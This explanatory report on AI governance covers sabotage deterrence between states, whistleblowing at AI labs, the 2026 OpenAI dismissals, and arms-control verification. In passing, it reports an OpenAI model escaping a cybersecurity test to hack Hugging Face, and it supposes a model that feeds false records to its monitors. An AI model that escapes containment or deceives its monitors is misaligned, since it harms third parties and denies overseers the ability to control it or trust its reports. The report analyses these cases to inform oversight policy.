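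Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but say that any race to superintelligence would have this problem with or without MAIM. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also think a vague limit can deter. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the exact limit. That is a fair reply to the demand for precise limits, but it does much less to answer the worry about false alarms, since a government with sabotage plans ready can act on a mistaken report faster than one without them.

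Arnold also warns that the spying MAIM relies on might turn into industrial espionage, because watching a rival's progress is so close to stealing the secrets needed to overtake it. Delaney thinks a country that expected to keep stealing the leader's models might see no need for sabotage.

Under MAIM, Barnett and Scher (2025) say in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, labs would have to be secure enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, yet open enough for rival states to watch and sabotage them. Delaney draws the odd conclusion that people who favour MAIM should oppose the strictest cybersecurity for AI labs. Barnett and Scher, who would prefer an internationally agreed halt, rate the risk of war under mutual sabotage as high and the risk of losing control of AI as medium. They rate the risk of losing control as high if the American government races to build superintelligence.

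### Would the threat deter anyone?

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, an early response to the theory, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of the RAND Corporation warned that states might attack too early on poor intelligence, and called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Their most difficult objection for MAIM concerns incentives. A country loses its AI project if it gives in to the threat, and also if it ignores the threat and is successfully attacked. If sabotage worked nine times in ten, carrying on would still leave a one-in-ten chance of winning, whereas stopping would leave none. The threat deters only if an attack would make the target lose more than the project itself.

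Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total power is the coercive act, and that threatening to stop it is self-defence. They think MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop every project. A determined rival would have to spend money on protecting its data centres instead of on research, and if it did so while refusing to negotiate, others would learn how hostile it was. They doubt any state would press on against such a response.

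This answers part of the objection, because a threat that only slows a rival may still be worth making. But the protection that slows the rival at first also makes later sabotage harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that if AI projects became very resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which they consider dangerously unstable. In *When the Cloud Becomes a Target*, the defence analysts Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek (2026) already urge governments to add such protection by spreading data centres over a wider area.

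*Refining MAIM*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that works on extinction risk from AI, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. The forbidden action must be impossible without crossing a "red line", and others must be able to monitor that line and explain it clearly. The country making the threat must have the ability and the will to carry it out. The threatened harm must exceed what the other side hopes to gain, and the other side must respond to costs and benefits. MIRI finds that MAIM in its current form falls short. The conditions about the red line are hard to meet for intelligence recursion, because labs hand research over to AI gradually and indoors.

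In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi thinks the condition about will is just as doubtful. Every major power would have to take superintelligence seriously and believe that the others also took it seriously and would act. North Korea bet correctly that nobody would go far enough to stop it from building nuclear weapons.

Past cyber operations by states give limited support to both sides. The Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, examined operations between 2000 and 2016 and found that few aimed at a decisive effect. Attacks did not lead to more attacks, which makes escalation from minor sabotage look less likely. But they did not deter attacks either, and none was an attempt to stop superintelligence.

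Two of the RAND critics have since worked on alternatives. Mazarr proposes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the United States and China restrain themselves, reassure each other and become harder to harm. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States prepare to withstand a rival's advanced AI without trying to slow anyone down.

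### How much time sabotage buys

Zvi doubts that a few months of delay would be worth much, and a delay might be no longer than that. Suppose a country has 100 units of computing power and the total doubles every year. An attack destroys 90 units but leaves the chip factories and building plans intact.

| Years after the attack | Computing power without the attack | Computing power after the attack |
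|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 | 200 | 110 |
| 2 | 400 | 310 |
| 3 | 800 | 710 |

The country reaches 200 units about five months late and 800 units only about a month late, because its new equipment soon far exceeds what it lost. The real delay could be longer, since researchers would lose time while they had few computers, and an attacker could also hit the factories later. It could be shorter if the government gave the surviving computers to its best lab. If the attack hit only the leader, the second-place lab would limit the gain, as in the earlier example.

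In the Second World War the Allies had an unusually good target. German physicists wanted heavy water for a nuclear reactor, and their main source was a single plant at Vemork in occupied Norway. Leif Tronstad, a Norwegian chemist who had helped design the plant, escaped to Britain and helped plan the attacks. In the first attempt, in November 1942, 41 men on the British side died and the attackers never reached the plant. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos blew up the equipment and destroyed about 500 kilograms of heavy water without firing a shot.

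Production resumed within months. American bombers attacked in November 1943, killing more than 20 Norwegian civilians, and Germany decided to move the remaining heavy water home. In February 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it, killing 14 Norwegians and four Germans.

Kurt Diebner, one of the leaders of the German project, said after the war that losing the Norwegian supply was the main reason Germany never got a reactor working. The historian Mark Walker has stressed that the German army had decided by early 1942, before any of these attacks, that nuclear weapons would not affect the war. They can both be right, because the raids may have kept Germany from getting a reactor working without delaying a bomb it wasn't trying to build. By the time the ferry sank, British intelligence had concluded that the programme was making no real progress, though nobody in London could be certain.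 The raids were also more effective because German physicists had wrongly ruled out graphite, which the Americans used in their first reactor. A lab that lost access to chips would have a strong reason to look for methods that needed fewer.

Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in June 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built it, though neither has officially confirmed this. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that the worm may have destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's roughly 9,000 centrifuges.

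According to the Times, officials in the Obama administration believed the campaign had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, in a 2013 article for the *RUSI Journal*, found the evidence of damage inconclusive and thought the attack might even have helped Iran in the long run. Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing throughout, but it might have grown much more without the worm, and nobody outside the programme knows how much more.

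The worm also spread to about 100,000 computers, and once researchers found it, anyone could study it. In August 2012 an attack that American officials blamed on Iran wiped about 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco. The US National Security Agency later judged, in a memo that was leaked, that Iran had learned from the cyberattacks against it.

Even a short delay may have been valuable, because one American aim, the Times reported, was to persuade Israel not to bomb Iran's nuclear sites. But by 2015 Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges, twice as many as before the attack. It then agreed to cut them to about 6,000 and admit more inspectors in return for relief from sanctions. That deal held until after the United States withdrew in 2018.

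## How whistleblowing differs from spying, and how well it works

Unlike a spy, an employee may come across evidence of danger while doing their job, and can report it without deceiving anyone. Whistleblowers and spies also tend to differ in whom they tell, how much they take and whether they accept responsibility for their actions.

Whether an employee's access to information is legitimate depends partly on their purpose. An engineer who finds an alarming test result in their own project has done nothing wrong, but one who searches colleagues' folders for something to send outside is behaving more like a spy, even if the lab's computers let them open every file.

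A whistleblower goes to the board or a regulator, and sometimes to the public if neither acts, whereas a spy tells whoever gains from the secret. Whistleblowers should also take only what they need. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), an employee had copied almost 11 gigabytes of company files while pursuing a claim that her employer had defrauded the government. A federal appeals court saw some merit in excusing whistleblowers who take documents, but said they would have to show that they reasonably needed the files, which she had not done. Daniel Ellsberg was more selective with the Pentagon Papers, and kept the four volumes on peace negotiations from the newspapers to avoid disrupting diplomacy.

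Ellsberg also surrendered to the authorities and stood trial, until a judge dismissed the case in 1973 because of government misconduct. Whistleblowers don't have to go that far, and many have good reason to hide their names from their employers. But a regulator who knows their identity can ask how they learned something and whether they stand to profit, which are questions a spy usually hopes to avoid.

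### Joining a lab to report on it, or telling its competitor

Edward Snowden resembled a spy in how he got his final access, but he gave the documents to journalists, as a whistleblower might, and soon named himself. He told the South China Morning Post in 2013 that he had taken his last job, with a contractor to the US National Security Agency, to gather evidence about the agency's hacking, though his career in intelligence was real. A federal appeals court later found that one programme he exposed, the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, went beyond what Congress had authorised. Snowden has never stood trial. A congressional committee said he took more than 1.5 million documents, most of them unrelated to individual privacy, but he disputed its report.

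Someone who joined an AI lab planning to copy its files would be in a similar position, and a false CV would make it worse, as it did for the reporters at Food Lion. Someone who only feared the lab before joining is in a different position. Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes Mikita Balesni, who wrote publicly while working at OpenAI that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. An employer that hires or keeps someone with publicly stated fears knows about those fears, so the employee deceives nobody by staying and reporting a danger they happen to find.

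An employee who finds evidence of danger and takes it to a competitor instead of a regulator is much closer to a spy. The competitor can't inspect the lab or order it to stop, and may use the information to build the same dangerous system. If the competitor then hires the employee, outsiders will reasonably question the employee's motives.

The exception is when the competitor is itself in danger. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. An OpenAI employee who saw this happening would have had good reason to call Hugging Face immediately. Hugging Face would have needed to know which servers were under attack, but not how OpenAI had trained the model.

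### When should an employee speak out?

Suppose an engineer discovers that an unreleased model has been feeding false records to the software that monitors it, and that a manager is hiding this from the lab's board. Philosophers have offered several accounts of what such an employee may or must do.

The business ethicist Richard De George developed the best-known account around 1980, partly in response to the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. He thought employees may go public if three conditions hold:

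1. The company's product or policy will do serious harm to the public.
2. They have told their immediate superior.
3. If that achieved nothing, they have tried every other channel inside the company, up to the board.

They are obliged to go public only if they also have documents that would convince an impartial observer and good reason to think speaking out will bring the necessary change.

On this account, the engineer should first take the records to the board, which may not know about them. This is sensible because the directors can stop the project faster than any regulator. But it also gives the manager time to delete the evidence, and it could take too long if the model is about to escape. The condition of serious harm is harder to meet. De George had in mind products like the Pinto, which had already burned people, whereas the engineer knows only that a model has behaved deceptively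 and might do something much worse.

Michael Davis, in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), objected that real whistleblowers seldom prevent the harm they report. He gave the example of Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who argued against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 but testified about the decision only after its seven astronauts had died. Davis thought Boisjoly still had to testify, to avoid being complicit in his employer's wrongdoing. On Davis's theory, employees must reveal what they learned at work if they believe, correctly and with good reason, that their organisation is doing serious wrong and that their own work will contribute to it unless they speak.

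This puts a heavy duty on the engineer, whose monitoring software makes the model look safer than it is. The engineer would have to speak even if they expected nobody to listen. But a recruiter who saw the same records might have no such duty, because recruiting contributes so little to the deception. That seems wrong if thousands of lives are at risk. Davis explains why people feel they can't stay silent about their own work, but anyone who knows that strangers could be harmed has a reason to speak up to prevent it.

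In *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (2015), Candice Delmas calls disclosing state secrets without permission "political vigilantism", because it overrides a boundary that the state is entitled to draw. She thinks it can be justified if the public ought to know and debate the information and the discloser acts with restraint. Her account also covers acquiring secrets without permission, so it comes closer than the others to defending a spy.

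A lab's secrecy has less democratic authority behind it than a government's, so breaching it should be easier to justify. But some of a lab's secrets protect the public, because a thief could use them to copy a dangerous model. Delmas's reasoning would support the engineer in telling the public that the model deceived its monitors, but not in releasing the code that shows how.

### What the law protects

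| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Defend Trade Secrets Act | Anyone, but only from trade-secret claims | A suspected violation of law | Officials or a lawyer, in confidence, or a court under seal |
| California's SB 53 | Employees | Violations of law, and for some safety staff catastrophic risks | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers or colleagues able to act |
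| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, applicants and others with a work connection | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | The company, the authorities and, in some cases, the public |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law, security flaws and neglected dangers | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors |

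The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret solely to report or investigate a suspected violation. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), a federal judge in Massachusetts let an insurer sue a manager who said he had taken documents to show his lawyer, because the court could not yet tell whether he had used them for anything else. The act does not excuse unauthorised access to files, such as hacking, or stop an employer from firing a whistleblower.

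SB 53, California's frontier AI law, forbids retaliation against whistleblowers. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, any employee may report a violation of the law, such as a false statement about how a lab manages catastrophic risk. Staff "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" critical safety incidents may also report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law, though it is unclear how many people that includes. Large developers must give these staff an anonymous internal channel, update them monthly on the company's response to their report, and inform the board every quarter.

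The engineer's position under SB 53 would depend on where the model deceived its monitors. If the deception happened in ordinary use and clearly increased catastrophic risk, the lab would have to tell the state within 15 days, and any employee could report its failure to do so. If the deception happened only in a test designed to provoke it, the lab would not have to report the incident. The engineer could then report it under SB 53 only as one of the covered staff, with reasonable cause to believe that the danger was catastrophic.

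SB 53 does not protect contractors or outside evaluators, although labs use both to test their models. LawAI also points out that the state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, which is trivial to a large lab. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company much more, and the law makes such a suit easier to win by shifting part of the burden of proof to the company.

In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It shields whistleblowers from liability for how they obtained the information, unless obtaining it was a crime in itself. Whistleblowers may go public if they reasonably believe the danger is imminent or if the authorities fail to act in time. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, so a lab that neglects a serious danger may be breaking the law even before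 anyone is hurt. But the directive works through national employment laws, which may be little help to someone a lab fires in San Francisco.

### Dangers that break no law

American whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and much of what people fear from AI labs is legal. SB 53 goes further, but only for catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping to create a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

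As LawAI notes, this definition leaves out a danger of 49 deaths, and a model that kills hundreds of people in separate incidents. It also leaves out a cyberattack that a person directs, however large, and a lab whose leaders want to use AI to gain power over everyone else, as Musk and his co-founders feared Hassabis would. SB 53 would not protect an employee who reported such a plan unless the plan also broke a law.

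The US Senate's proposed *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would close much of this gap. It covers any failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. A worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back and twice their lost pay, and no contract could waive that right. The bill protects only "lawful" acts, so it wouldn't help someone who broke into a computer to get the evidence.

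*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses the Hugging Face attack to show why whistleblower protection matters. If an OpenAI employee had foreseen the attack and warned the government, it is unclear whether any current law would have protected them.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported on 5 November that Grassley had tried to fast-track the bill in late September and that it was still pending. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Congress is also considering a separate package that would replace state frontier-safety laws, including California's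 SB 53, with federal rules. Unless the package kept or matched SB 53's whistleblower protections, employees could lose some of their current protections.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three worked on AI safety, and two had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Their dismissal started a public dispute over the difference between a whistleblower, a careless employee and a leaker.

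OpenAI had given researchers from the evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research access to its offices for six days for that investigation, according to Geo News (2026). Korbak was the researchers' main technical contact. METR published a detailed report in late August, and on 12 September Altman promised to give outside evaluators more access.

On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had "parted ways with" three unnamed people who had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. No public evidence connects the dismissals to the recorder that OpenAI found in its conference room on 30 September.

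The researchers responded on 8 October with posts on X and a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. Korbak wrote that the company told him verbally it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. "Talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express (2026) published in full. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning.

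Balesni said the company told him he was "speaking too much" to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. The Associated Press (2026) reported that he had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models easy to monitor and that, according to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

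Wang, by contrast, wrote that OpenAI had fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for work and could not get the IT staff to remove her access afterwards. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reported the researchers' account that she had opened a sensitive email by accident and told an executive. All three denied being the source of a news article about new OpenAI models that would be harder to monitor. They also said that board members and senior executives had known about their outside contacts.

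OpenAI answered the next day that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It said the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns and that it had never fired anyone for raising them. It told the American broadcaster NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

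OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, who received it or which rules they broke. METR declined to comment. OpenAI may be protecting the researchers' privacy or preparing for a lawsuit, but without these details outsiders cannot tell whether this was a serious leak or an excuse. The letter asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". If the rules were that unclear, a researcher could have broken one in good faith.

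The researchers also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors and to keep its models monitorable. OpenAI said it strongly agreed. Zvi points out that it would have said so whether or not it meant it, so the answer is weak evidence. A better test will be how much access OpenAI gives outside evaluators, and whether its remaining staff feel free to talk to them.

Both accounts could be partly true, because someone can raise real dangers and also break rules. The question would then be whether OpenAI would have fired a less critical employee for the same conduct. In a retaliation case under California law, the employee must first show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then prove that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

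But the researchers' contacts with METR may not count as protected reports. METR is neither a government authority nor part of OpenAI, so it isn't a permitted recipient under SB 53, and the federal bill would not add it. Korbak's warnings to his managers might qualify if he reasonably believed the danger was catastrophic. The law therefore protects employees less if they consult outside experts than if they go straight to the attorney general, although consulting experts first might prevent a false alarm.

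### Leopold Aschenbrenner and the "Right to Warn" letter

OpenAI had fired another safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the company fired his colleague Pavel Izmailov at the same time, and that it was unclear what either had leaked.

Aschenbrenner later said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets, and had shared it with board members. By his account, he was officially fired mainly over a different document, a set of ideas about safety that he had sent to outside researchers for comment six months earlier. But he said the company told him he would have got only a warning if he hadn't shared the security memo, according to Zvi's *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024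 that his security concerns had not led to his departure.

If his account is right, OpenAI punished him for telling its board about a danger, which is what De George would have wanted him to do. But he knew which document he was accused of leaking, so he could defend himself in public, whereas Korbak says he never learned what he had done.

The similarity between the cases makes OpenAI's denials harder to believe, but it doesn't prove that the company retaliated. Safety researchers often need to consult outsiders, so they are more likely than most staff both to annoy their managers and to break a confidentiality rule.

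In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. They said confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks were not yet illegal.

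One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked losing nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on such agreements, as Sayidali and colleagues recount.

The signatories wanted companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They also asked companies not to punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. SB 53 has since created the anonymous internal channel, but the law still doesn't protect employees who go to an independent organisation, the kind of contact at issue in the 2026 dismissals.

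Platformer complained that the signatories gave few details of what they feared. More details might have made the warning more persuasive, but would also have exposed the signatories to the legal trouble they were writing about.

### Does whistleblowing work?

The best evidence comes from corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17% of them to light, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission. But in 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person said they had been fired, pushed out or given significantly different duties as a result.

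Reporting a dangerous AI model may well be harder than reporting fraud, because an investigator can check a fraud against the company's accounts, while a warning about AI is often a forecast that experts dispute. Even so, an employee can hand over the test results and explain them, which gives a regulator far more to work with than an anonymous tip from a competitor.

Mordechai Vanunu's case shows that even striking evidence may achieve little against a government determined to continue. Vanunu worked for about nine years as a technician at Israel's secret nuclear plant near Dimona. Before leaving in 1985, he smuggled in a camera and took about 60 photographs, some showing equipment for separating plutonium and models of bomb parts. He gave them to the *Sunday Times* in London, which had nuclear scientists question him and published the story on 5 October 1986. From his account of how much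 plutonium the plant produced, the scientists concluded that Israel had enough for 100 to 200 warheads, several times most earlier estimates.

By then Israel had captured him. An agent of Mossad, its foreign intelligence service, had befriended him in London and persuaded him to fly with her to Rome, where her colleagues drugged him and put him on a ship to Israel. A court tried him in secret and convicted him of treason and espionage, although he had not worked for any foreign state. He served his full 18-year sentence, more than 11 years of it in solitary confinement. After his release in 2004, Israel barred him from leaving the country or speaking to foreigners without permission, and jailed him again for breaking these rules.

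Vanunu had real access as an employee and made what he knew public, but he took his photographs secretly and went straight to a foreign newspaper. De George would have asked him to complain internally first, but that would have been pointless because Israel's leaders had created the programme and knew far more about it than he did.

His disclosure informed outsiders much more than it changed Israel's behaviour. Norway, which had sold Israel heavy water in 1959 on condition that it be used peacefully, pressed for inspections. Israel refused, but agreed in 1990 to sell back about half of the heavy water. It never opened its weapons programme to inspectors, and it may have gained from the publicity, since its enemies had better reason to fear its bombs. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute has in recent years estimated Israel's arsenal at about 90 warheads. That is below the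 range in the *Sunday Times*, so the newspaper's experts may have overestimated the plant's output even though they had an insider's photographs.

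## What arms-control verification shows about watching by agreement and by stealth

Vanunu's photographs led to no inspection partly because Israel had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so international inspectors had no right to enter the plant at Dimona. American scientists had toured it by agreement in the 1960s, but their Israeli hosts decided what to show them, and the scientists missed the underground works that Vanunu later photographed. Watching by agreement can fail too, but it worked for decades between the Cold War superpowers, who promised to leave certain things in view.

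### The spying that the superpowers agreed to accept

On 26 May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. Each feared that an enemy with good defences might dare to strike first. The Soviet Union would not accept foreign inspectors on its territory, so both relied on "national technical means", a state's own remote monitoring tools, such as satellites. Article XII allowed each side to use these tools in line with international law, and barred it from interfering with the other side's tools or deliberately concealing things from them.

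A companion agreement on offensive missiles, which the Aerospace Corporation (2021) reprints, has the same rules. Neither agreement required anyone to change existing construction practices. A shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could keep the roof, but putting up a new one to block a satellite's view would have broken the agreement.

The treaty did not protect human spies. The Soviet Union had executed Oleg Penkovskiy in 1963 for telling the West about its missiles, and it could still lawfully execute later spies for doing the same.

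Several things kept the arrangement stable. By 1972 each country had been photographing the other from orbit for about a decade, so each gave up little by accepting the practice and would have lost its own view of the other by ending it. The treaty limited large radars and launch sites, which take years to build, so a side that discovered cheating would still have time to respond. It also set up a Standing Consultative Commission where both sides could raise suspicions privately. According to a history published with the text of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), both governments thought the treaty had worked well in its first five years and needed no amendment. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) adds that the treaty's supporters used it to pursue disarmament, stability and national advantage at once, so people with different aims had a reason to keep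 it.

Detecting a violation did not end it quickly. American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia in 1983, but the Soviet government did not admit until 1989 that the radar violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002 because it wanted to build missile defences, not because the monitoring had failed.

AI companies have no equivalent agreement. Anyone may study satellite images of data centres, as Epoch AI does, but no lab has promised its rivals that it won't hide its data centres. Trade-secret law encourages companies to hide things, because it protects only secrets that they take reasonable steps to keep. A court ruled against photographers who had flown over DuPont's unfinished plant. Labs could sign a contract that let outsiders check certain facts, but until they do, a lab that covertly watches a rival can't claim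 that the rival has agreed to be watched.

### Spying under the cover of inspection in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check most of this disarmament. Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post that American intelligence services had placed agents and equipment in UNSCOM's teams for three years to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, without UNSCOM's knowledge.

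The opportunity to spy came when UNSCOM changed how it monitored distant sites with video cameras. According to a CBS News summary of the Post's report, American technicians who installed and maintained the new system were working for US intelligence, and the equipment also intercepted messages between Iraqi commanders and their forces in the field.

The State Department's spokesman had said in January that the United States never worked "with anyone at UNSCOM" to gather information to undermine the Iraqi regime. That wording didn't rule out spying without UNSCOM's knowledge. A report reposted by Global Policy Forum also quotes the former inspector Scott Ritter, who pointed out that the guards who hid Iraq's weapons also protected Saddam Hussein. Even an honest search for the weapons would therefore have revealed information useful to someone who wanted to kill him.

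A UN spokesman said that the allegations of US spying, if true, would damage the UN's disarmament work worldwide, The Irish Times reported in *UN must \`act firmly' on US spy charges*. A UN panel then recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*.

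Iraq had obstructed UNSCOM for years, and the inspectors had left in December 1998, just before American and British bombing, so the revelations alone did not end the inspections. But the reports showed that Iraq's complaints about spying were partly true, which made it harder to argue for the inspectors' return. Inspectors did not return until November 2002, and during those years American agencies formed many of their mistaken beliefs about Iraq's weapons.

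AI companies similarly fear that evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. If a lab planted an informant in an evaluator's team and its rival found out, honest evaluators could lose access across the industry.

### How a disclosure led inspectors to Natanz

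On 14 August 2002 Alireza Jafarzadeh, a spokesman for an exiled Iranian opposition group, held a press conference in Washington. He said that Iran was keeping nuclear programmes secret from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, and named two places under construction, Natanz and Arak (*Remarks by Alireza Jafarzadeh on New Information on Top Secret Projects*, 2002). Gerami and Goldschmidt (2012) describe the inspection that followed as one of the most intensive in the agency's history.

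The agency could check his claims for itself. It asked Iran about both sites in September, and by December satellite photographs in the media suggested that Natanz was a uranium enrichment plant, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Events in the lead up to and aftermath of the Iraq war*. The IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, visited Iran in February 2003, and in June he reported that Iran had failed to declare certain nuclear materials and activities, according to RFE/RL. Inspectors also found traces of highly enriched uranium, which might have looked like proof of a bomb programme without their further inquiries. Those inquiries suggested that most of the uranium had arrived on second-hand equipment from abroad.

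Someone may well have obtained the original information by spying. The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* notes a widespread belief that Israeli intelligence passed it to the exiles, who also wanted to overthrow Iran's government. The exiles' later claims were not always reliable. In 2015 they announced another secret site and showed a photograph of a heavy door said to be there. Outside analysts soon traced the photograph to the website of a company that sold safes.

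Spies used the weapons inspections in Iraq as cover, whereas at Natanz the inspectors received a tip from outside and checked it themselves. Someone who learns of a danger at an AI lab could similarly report it to an evaluator who already has access to the lab. But Iran was legally required to accept inspections, and most AI labs can refuse them.

### When inspection makes a state less safe

States could save a great deal of money by agreeing not to build weapons, but they rarely make such agreements. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) blame monitoring, because a state may have to reveal things that would help an enemy attack it in order to prove that it is keeping an agreement.

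Suppose a treaty allows a country 20 mobile missile launchers, and it hides two in each of ten forests. To deter a surprise attack, the country needs at least five launchers that would survive one. If inspectors visit seven forests, its rival learns where 14 launchers are. The other six are still safe, but the three unvisited forests could hide any number of illegal launchers. If inspectors visit all ten, they can confirm that there are only 20, but the rival then knows where every launcher is. Because no number of visits both proves compliance and leaves enough launchers hidden, the country refuses the treaty even if it would have complied.

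Better monitoring can sometimes verify limits on weapons without revealing where the weapons are. Under a 1987 treaty, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and checked what left its gates. Inspectors at a factory can count weapons without learning where they go. The ABM Treaty was even easier to monitor, because each side already knew where the other's large radars and launch sites were.

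An AI lab that opens itself to inspection mainly risks being copied. It might also be attacked if governments adopted the threats of sabotage in MAIM, since a list of its data centres would show attackers what to target. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that agreements on technologies with both civilian and military uses are hardest to reach when inspectors can't easily tell the two uses apart and the technology is used throughout the economy. AI seems to have both problems. The same chips can answer customers' questions or train a dangerous model, and an inspector checking which they are doing may see a lot of confidential business information.

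### Asking citizens to report their own state

Joseph Rotblat, who left Los Alamos in 1944, later promoted "societal verification". Under this idea, every country that signed a disarmament treaty would pass a law giving its citizens the right and duty to report violations to an international body. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, he urged scientists to act as whistleblowers and mentioned Vanunu as someone who had suffered greatly for doing so.

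As in the unilateralist's curse, the chance that at least one person acts rises with the number who could, but here that can help expose violations. If 500 people know about an illegal project and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is more than 99%. With 50 people, it falls to 39%. A government planning a large violation would therefore have to trust a great many people. But if 500 people worked on a lawful project and each had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly reporting it, there would also be a 39% chance of at least one false alarm, so somebody would still have to inspect the site.

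The chances are not independent either, because a brutal government can frighten everyone at once. Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in August 1995. Iraq then handed UNSCOM boxes of documents it had been hiding, apparently because it expected him to reveal their contents. Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996, and gunmen killed him within days.

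Large AI projects usually involve enough people for this to work, and most staff at American labs have less to fear than an Iraqi official. But no international body exists to receive their reports, and people who talk to outside experts may lose their jobs, as the dismissals at OpenAI suggest.

### Proposals for checking an AI agreement

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) lists ten ways to check whether a country or company is keeping an agreement on AI. Five need little cooperation from the suspected party, including satellite images, energy use, customs records and whistleblowers. Three require access to data centres, chip factories or AI developers, and two require changes to the chips themselves.

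Yonadav Shavit described one of the more ambitious chip-based methods in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). It is meant to enforce limits on large training runs, and works roughly as follows:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a record of the model it is training.
2. The lab keeps a log of the data and settings it used.
3. Inspectors examine a sample of chips and ask the lab to account for the records they find.
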